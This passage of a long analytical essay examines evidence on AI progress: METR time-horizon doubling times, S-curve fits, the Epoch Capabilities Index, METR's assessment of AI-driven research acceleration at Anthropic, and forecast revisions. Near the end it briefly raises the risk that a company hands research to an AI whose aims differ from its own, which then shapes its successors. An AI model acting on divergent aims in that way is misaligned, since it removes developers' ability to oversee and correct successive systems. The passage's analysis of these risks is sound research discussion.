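Some of the fall in the doubling time, from seven months to 4.3, comes from counting only from 2023, which leaves out the slower early years. On the old tasks, that change alone gives 165 days, or 5.4 months. The rest of the fall came from the new tasks, which lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, making the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Counting from 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months.

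The third version came out on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays two figures from The Information: a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. A doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the January figures for growth since 2023 and since 2024. So AI kept up its recent pace on these tasks, and there is no clear sign that it went faster still. (The update also included tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse, and Naam (2026), in *The Most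 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much shorter horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google.)

The estimates for single models are far less exact than the smooth chart suggests:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
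| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

All but the last row come from the January set of tasks. Faisal gives no interval for Astra.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that its lower end is no higher than the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the number 12 is too uncertain to carry much weight. This doesn't mean the two models may be equally good, because both tried the same tasks, and much of the uncertainty is about whether those tasks are typical, which affects both estimates in the same direction.

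### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

As with the MATH benchmark, the fairest test of the trend is a forecast made before the results came in. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, made one on 14 January 2026 and revisits it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The forecast was for the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then held the record at about 5 hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra predicted 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

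On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She did not take that figure literally, and was more impressed by the model's results on the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. She found it hard to believe that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

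The doubling time makes a great difference over a single year. If the horizon starts at 5 hours and doubles every T months, then after twelve months it is

5 × 2^(12/T) hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon after twelve months |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours |
| 4.3 months | 35 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours |
| 2.9 months | 88 hours |

Reaching Cotra's revised guess of 100 hours would require a doubling time of about 2.8 months. Her long-run figure is a little higher than the 16 hours in the table because it covers about thirteen months, from the release of Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 to the end of 2026.

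If Astra's time horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, though the result was just at the edge of the range she had thought likely. Her March guess may turn out too high, unless one of the models released since September has done far better. Extending the growth seen since 2023 would have given the closest prediction. Someone who had expected AI to stall would have predicted about 5 hours.

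People have also overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on the tasks METR was using at the time.

### Few long tasks, and times that nobody measured

The strongest criticism of the chart concerns the longest tasks, of which there are few. The January set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the human time came from an expert for 29 per cent of tasks in the whole set.

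METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less and that METR had to build much longer ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November tasks are longer, but Faisal reports that the times people need for them are again mostly estimates. Measuring those times would be very expensive, because four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work and give the length of only one task.

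If every estimate of how long a task takes a human were double the true value, every time horizon would be doubled too. Correcting the error would move the whole line on a logarithmic chart down by one doubling, but its slope, which gives the doubling time, would stay the same. A model that seemed to reach 40 hours in September would have reached only 20, and a true 40-hour model would arrive about four months later.

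An error that affects only the long tasks is worse, because it changes the slope. Going by GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 alone, the horizon grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes in 32 months, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every five months. If the long tasks really take half as long as METR thinks, Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 160 minutes and the doubling time rises to just under six months. Even an error this large leaves rapid exponential growth, because it removes only one of the 6.5 doublings.

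A more careful check supports the same conclusion. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact. That estimate may be based on only a few successful attempts, or none, and it ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

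The horizons were less robust. Their confidence intervals widened by 14 per cent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, presumably because people who succeed at a hard task tend to be quick, so their times understate how long it would take most professionals. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is about 1.2 doublings, or four to five months of progress at recent rates.

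ErnestScribbler could not use the public data to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. Faster growth would count against the stagnation view, but this possible bias also means the doubling time could still be wrong.

### Unequal steps in difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible function of it, f, and let the results determine its shape:

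ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t)).

If METR's assumption were correct, f would be a straight line. It is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For AI, a 30-minute task in METR's set is barely harder than a 2-minute one. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

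On all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, the flexible version was better than the straight line at predicting success on tasks left out of the fitting. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fall in or near the flat stretch. For the strongest models, the two versions are nearly the same.

Nguyen and Fithian still do not challenge the exponential trend in METR's chart. They also estimated each model's ability, α, without converting it to time. When they rescaled these abilities and laid them over METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. METR's straight line had in effect averaged out the flat stretch, so its chart records ability well even where its units should not be called "minutes".

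The finding matters more for forecasts. Nobody knows the shape of f beyond 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons will rise quickly even if models improve little. If they are much harder, horizons will stall even as models keep improving. Extrapolating to month-long tasks assumes that the line stays straight beyond the measured range.

### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve

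*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models, up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. By the paper's measure, the S-curve also fitted much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340.

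That comparison favours the S-curve more than it should, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. An error of 20 per cent is one minute for a model with a horizon of 5 minutes and 34 minutes for a model with a horizon of 170 minutes. Because the errors are squared, the second counts more than a thousand times as much as the first, so the last few models largely determine the fit.

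The fitted curve also made an implicit prediction. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling when it passes the inflection point. METR's old estimates for the models on either side of June 2025 were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4. The ceiling must therefore have been around 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later METR added Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of its interval is above five hours. (The newer tasks give recent models somewhat longer horizons, but not by enough to explain an estimate of 12 hours.)

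That particular curve was wrong, but this does not refute S-curves in general, because a defender can always draw another with a higher ceiling. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in the data can greatly change the ceiling of a curve fitted only to its early part. The second reason justifies distrusting any estimate of the ceiling, but it does not show that there is no ceiling. Ge and colleagues say that the data alone cannot rule out either view.

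The table below shows why. All three columns start at 5 hours and at first double about every four months. The first keeps doubling at that rate, while the second levels off at 500 hours and the third at 100.

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 500 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| 12 | 40 | 37 | 30 |
| 16 | 80 | 70 | 46 |
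| 24 | 320 | 196 | 77 |

After a year, the highest and lowest figures differ by a third. The top of METR's interval is four times the bottom for Opus 4.5 and twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6, so the measurements are too rough to distinguish the columns. After two years, the lowest ceiling would be obvious, but 320 and 196 hours would still fit inside the interval for a single model.

The doubling time is a more sensitive guide than any single horizon. On an S-curve with ceiling K, the growth rate at horizon h is

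r × (1 − h/K),

where r is the rate at the very start. When the horizon is a fifth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by a fifth and the doubling time is 25 per cent longer. That is about the distance from METR's January estimate of 131 days to the top of its interval, so a slowdown of this size could easily go unnoticed. As a rough guide, then, the chart is compatible with a ceiling only five times as high as today's best horizon, or about 200 hours if Astra's is 40. By the time the doubling time has visibly doubled, the horizon is already at half its ceiling. The chart would give the stagnation view's supporters their evidence late.

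Ge and colleagues' argument is stronger than the curve they fitted. They suggest that AI's ability is the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. A young technology adds to the overall growth rate, and after its inflection point it adds almost nothing. The product can look exponential for years, but growth ends after the last technology matures unless somebody finds a new one. Their fitted model put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The November update shows no slowdown after June 2026, which counts against the second estimate, but only weakly, because the tasks changed in between. The general idea fits 2024 well, when reasoning models took over from larger pretraining runs. It also implies that extending the straight line on METR's chart partly assumes discoveries that nobody has made yet.

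A ceiling on the horizon might matter less than it seems, because long projects can often be split up. Cotra points out that nobody would divide an hour of debugging among several people, since each step depends on the last. But in a month's work on an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the stock list. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, and Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are more like a collection of short tasks than they look. If so, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out.

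She doubts that this will fully work. People on a long project benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole that a list of tickets doesn't capture, and dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that grasp might take two months. But agents are cheap and can write far more documentation than any human team would have the patience for. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. On that scale, a project that splits easily would count as short even if it took many hours of work in total, while a proof that one mathematician has to think about for a year would still count as a year.

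## AI research done by AI: whether progress is speeding up

If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, progress is fast but its pace is constant. The argument from progress doesn't depend on that pace rising, but some people expect it to rise. AI models now do part of the work of building AI models, so each model could shorten the time to the next.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It says that this trend, taken far enough, leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, but that Anthropic has not reached that point. Because Anthropic could write eight times as much code and still improve its models no faster than before, a test of acceleration has to measure how quickly the models improve.

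### One scale for many benchmarks

The test that most of this debate relies on is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the mathematics. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

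A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Two benchmarks are enough to show how this works. Suppose that both have a slope of 0.1 and that three invented models get these scores:

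| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 73% |

The old model's ability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark. The middle model scores 88 per cent on that benchmark, which puts it 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × 20)) is 0.88. Its 27 per cent on the hard benchmark puts it 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark is 30 points harder than the easy one. The new model is 10 points above the hard benchmark and therefore 40 points above the old model, although the two have no benchmark in common. In practice the program also has to estimate the slopes, which takes many more overlapping scores.

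The size of a point is arbitrary, because the formula would predict the same scores if someone doubled every ability and difficulty and halved every slope. This doesn't affect a statement such as "progress is now twice as fast", because the size of a point cancels out when one rate is divided by another.

According to Epoch AI, the record score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier, so the top score rose about 20 points in twelve months. That is 1.4 times the usual rise, though each score has an error of several points.

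Growth in the index had already sped up once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, around the time of the rise of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues also found that a model's place on their scale predicts the logarithm of its METR time horizon fairly well. Steady growth in the index therefore corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals, while accelerating growth means the intervals get shorter.

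A single number hides specialisation. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that includes images. The formula also assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of ability, which nobody can check directly. Researchers write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. In *dprkay's Shortform*, comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) suspects that this may bias the index towards straight lines, which would make real changes of pace harder to see.

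### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Public scores only cover models that a company has released or let others test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also draws on internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied figures on training compute, staffing, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. They did not ask to try those models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could turn down individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected.

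METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI. A third-party summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says that it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The measure of acceleration is a ratio:

acceleration = slope since October 2025 / slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

On METR's chart the recent slope is about 29 points a year, going by dprkay's comments, which implies about 15 points a year before. Other ways of doing the analysis give other ratios:

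| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. From the benchmark scores alone, one could defend a speed-up of 10 per cent. METR based its judgement of "about twice" partly on other evidence, and not everyone on its team agreed with it. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that can be graded.

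The figure of 1.4 for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR thinks that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps ≈80%", though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

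So far AI has mostly sped up research that people direct. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

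There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR takes no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It also disclosed awkward details, such as a job offer from Anthropic that one team member had declined. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

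Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a story for the Associated Press, point out that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down. An estimate of two was also inconvenient because Anthropic's safety policy treats AI-driven progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate as a warning threshold. According to Brinsa, the company reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. An unpublished version of that report put the central estimate only slightly under two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

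METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two organisations' estimates are close, but both come from Anthropic's data, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### A jump or a steeper line

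The rise since October 2025 might not be a lasting change of pace. In spring 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above its previous models. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* links this jump to leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Opus. A company can move to a larger tier only occasionally, so if size explains the jump, progress could fall back to nearer its old pace.

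An invented example shows why a one-time jump is hard to rule out after a single year. If progress speeds up from 15 to 25 points a year, the score rises 25 points in the first year. It rises by the same amount if progress continues at 15 points a year with a single jump of 10 points after seven months.

| Months | Steeper line | Old pace plus a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 25 | 25 |
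| 18 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| 24 | 50 | 40 |

A one-time jump and a lasting speedup give the same total progress after twelve months. The difference appears later, when subsequent models either stay on the steeper trend line or fall below it.

Anthropic's internal models provide some of that later evidence. Mowshowitz argues that a jump at Mythos with no other change could fit the released models, but not the unreleased ones. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump plus a smaller change of slope, to 1.63 times the earlier pace, matched the data quite well. Starting the change ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave a pace of 1.69 times the earlier one. A delay makes sense, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and training its successor takes months.

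This mixed reading fits the public evidence at least as well as a clean doubling. It is also consistent with most of METR's conclusion, since progress 1.6 times as fast is still a large acceleration. However, METR's statement that training compute did not grow faster than before counts against it. If Mythos owed its jump to size, some of Anthropic's other models must have used less compute than the trend. dprkay considers this possible, but outsiders do not have the figures to check.

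nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, offered a different explanation after METR's report came out. The acceleration of 2024 showed up in OpenAI's models and not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's own line became steeper only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. The leading edge of the whole industry has therefore not sped up twice. Each company may have had the same single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it later.

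This is the most serious challenge to the claim that AI caused the speed-up, because nobody credits coding agents with the acceleration of 2024, when they were still poor. It also fits the figure of 1.4 for all developers. But Anthropic had been selling reasoning models since February 2025, months before its trend line steepened, so the scale of the training, not the idea of reasoning models, has to explain the delay. METR partly agrees about late 2025 but credits AI with keeping the pace high now. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view.

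If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the trend line should bend once and then run straight in 2027, and the boost may fade once training runs cannot devote a larger share of their compute to reinforcement learning. If AI's own research is responsible, the line should keep bending upwards as the models improve. dprkay already leans towards this second pattern, estimating a pace of about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and about twice only recently, but admits that the whole pattern could be noise.

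### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process by which AI could speed up AI into three stages:

1. Better models do more research labour.
2. More labour adds up to more total research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better models.

Davidson found the evidence strongest for the link from better models to more research labour, because a moderate rise in ECI had recently brought a large increase in the research work AI could do. In informal polls, Anthropic staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treats this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji in a chat channel.

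*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that a twelvefold gain in labour is consistent with a doubling of progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.) Models improve because training runs get bigger and algorithms get more efficient, and AI research mostly speeds up the improvement in algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the old growth, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 from compute plus 1.5 from algorithms makes 2). If they supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

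Research on algorithms in turn needs both labour and experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same number of chips, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that labour must now be about ten times as productive as it would be without AI, which is close to what the staff reported.

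The calculation uses round numbers that look invented but are reasonable, and Cotra says that substantially higher or lower figures are plausible. It still shows how much of a gain is lost in the feedback loop, since a tenfold gain in desk work becomes only a doubling in the models.

### Where scarce chips could break it

The square-root formula may be too generous in assuming that more labour always helps. Under it, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the output, even with no additional chips. Suppose a typical experiment takes ten days, six for people's work and four for waiting while the chips run. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, the experiment takes 4.6 days, a speed-up of 2.2. Even if the work takes no time, the experiment still takes four days, so research can never go more than 2.5 times as fast.

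Cotra's formula and the example with waiting are hard to tell apart at today's levels, but only in Cotra's formula can enough labour produce the next doubling. Davidson draws a similar conclusion from METR's report. He argues that a speed-up of about two without extra growth in compute contradicts some economists' strong view that labour barely helps when compute is scarce. But compute could still become the limit a little later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version of that view.

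Compute could also limit progress because some algorithms may only prove their worth in larger training runs. If so, even a large number of AI researchers could not find or use them with a fixed supply of chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted, which makes the finding weaker evidence for acceleration.

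The evidence changed Davidson's view of the last link, from effort to better models, only slightly. Reinforcement learning made progress easier for a while, so each unit of effort seems to have achieved somewhat more than expected. Davidson thinks it has become more likely that progress would keep accelerating after full automation, but that it "could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects automated research to make it two to three times as fast, and doubts that society could cope with that.

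### Naam's case against a runaway

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published six weeks before METR's report, argues that the loop in which AI helps build better AI is real but weak. Naam estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

What "sustain itself" means is easiest to see with a simplified loop. Let every point of progress on the index lead, after a full trip through the three stages, to g further points. Those lead to g² more, and so on. If g is below 1, the sum is

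1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g).

When g is 0.5, the loop eventually doubles the speed of progress, which then levels off. When g is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, so the sum has no limit. Naam's estimate corresponds very roughly to a g between 0.1 and 0.2, which would speed up progress by 11 to 25 per cent.

Naam gives several reasons for thinking that the feedback loop from better AI to faster AI research is weak. Real AI research is harder than benchmarks. Models improve much less than impressive figures about AI's help, including OpenAI's data on its own research, would suggest. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. Cotra's calculation also includes this growing difficulty, but the two disagree about whether AI's contribution is growing quickly enough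 to overcome it.

Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR reported a large acceleration soon afterwards. If AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as one reading of METR's report suggests, g in the simplified loop would be about 0.4, at least twice Naam's figure. It would be higher still if the latest models have not yet had their full effect. But 0.4 is well below 1, so a doubling of the pace does not by itself show that a runaway has begun.

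The real g may not stay constant. It should rise as models take over the research that people still do, and fall if chips run short or good ideas become rarer. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and called for better data.

### The AI Futures Project changes its forecasts

People at the AI Futures Project revised their views most. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI automating AI research during 2027. At the start of 2026 they thought their forecasts had been too aggressive. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent.

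Their forecasts then moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change.

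METR's report came out less than three months later. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

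Their reasoning starts from METR's two main figures. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the change, AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.7. (Treating the causes as factors that multiply gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

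| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence, most of it from one company. The factor of 1.7 also depends heavily on figures that METR calls uncertain. If AI caused 40 per cent of a doubling in the speed of progress instead of 80 per cent, its contribution is 2^0.4, or 1.3. Its contribution is also 1.3 if it caused 80 per cent of a 1.4-fold increase in speed, which is the increase METR found when it included all developers. A factor of 1.3 would have been at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected, and would hardly have justified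 such a large revision.

Lifland and colleagues are right to change their minds after an event they had thought very unlikely, and they published their earlier forecasts so that others could check them. But over the course of one year they have considered a range of different dates most likely, and the width of that range is a good measure of how little anyone knows. When they published the new dates, they were still working out why their model had failed, and they described that analysis as highly preliminary.

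### What a faster pace would change

The argument that rapid progress justifies worry holds even if METR is wrong. The lowest ratio among its alternative analyses is 1.1, which means that Anthropic's models still improved slightly faster than before. Those who offer the main rival explanations also describe rapid progress, but they attribute it to larger models or reinforcement learning, or doubt that it will accelerate again. Nothing in the dispute supports the claim that AI has stopped advancing, though a tenfold gain in labour that only doubles results is a clear case of diminishing returns. The blog that published Naam's essay similarly introduced it by saying that AI is improving so quickly that the debate about a runaway may matter little in practice.

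Acceleration mainly affects the fourth step of the argument, whether the means of control will be ready in time. Nobody knows how far today's best models are from dangerous systems, but suppose the distance is 28 points on the ECI. At 14 points a year, people have two years to prepare, and at twice that pace they have one. Some safety research would speed up too, because AI can help with it, but passing a law or training inspectors would not get much faster. Outsiders also don't know how much of the additional research capacity goes to safety. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion.

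Steady progress also gives outsiders time to study one generation of models before the next arrives. If the time between generations shrinks, companies will increasingly build new models using ones that nobody outside the company has seen. Lifland and colleagues' greatest fear is that a company will hand its research to an AI whose aims differ from the company's, because that AI would then shape its successors. According to METR, this has not happened at Anthropic, where people still direct the most important work.

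## Work outside benchmarks: judgement, reliability and economic returns

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often AI agents finish the work that its researchers give them. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

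Agents therefore improved a great deal in seven months but still failed at most jobs that would take a person an afternoon, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. The strongest current version of the stagnation view starts from this gap. Its supporters accept that models keep improving on tests, but argue that progress is far slower in real work, where instructions are vague and no program can mark the result.

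### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the method in September. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with their agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. The November figures use an updated version of this method.

Nobody timed a person doing the same work, and an AI model graded the work of other AI models. Leaving out unclear outcomes probably also removes many open-ended tasks, which would make the agents look better than they are. On the other hand, counting only unaided successes is strict, because an agent that needs one hint in six hours is still useful. In September OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

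The trend has a more serious problem, which is that researchers choose what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79 per cent for watching over training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Suppose that these two rates never changed, but that monitoring grew from 10 to 40 per cent of the delegated tasks and code made up the rest. The overall rate would have been

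- March: 0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% = 30%
- October: 0.4 × 79% + 0.6 × 25% = 47%

The agents would appear to have improved by 17 points even though they hadn't improved at all. The shares are hypothetical, but OpenAI reported in September that researchers were using agents much more for monitoring.

The bias can also go the other way. Researchers were handing over more high-level work too, so a three-hour job may have been debugging in March but harder design work in October. OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not isolate changes in capability. To measure those changes, it would have to give October's agents a fixed sample of March's tasks.

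### Twelve minutes at 80 per cent

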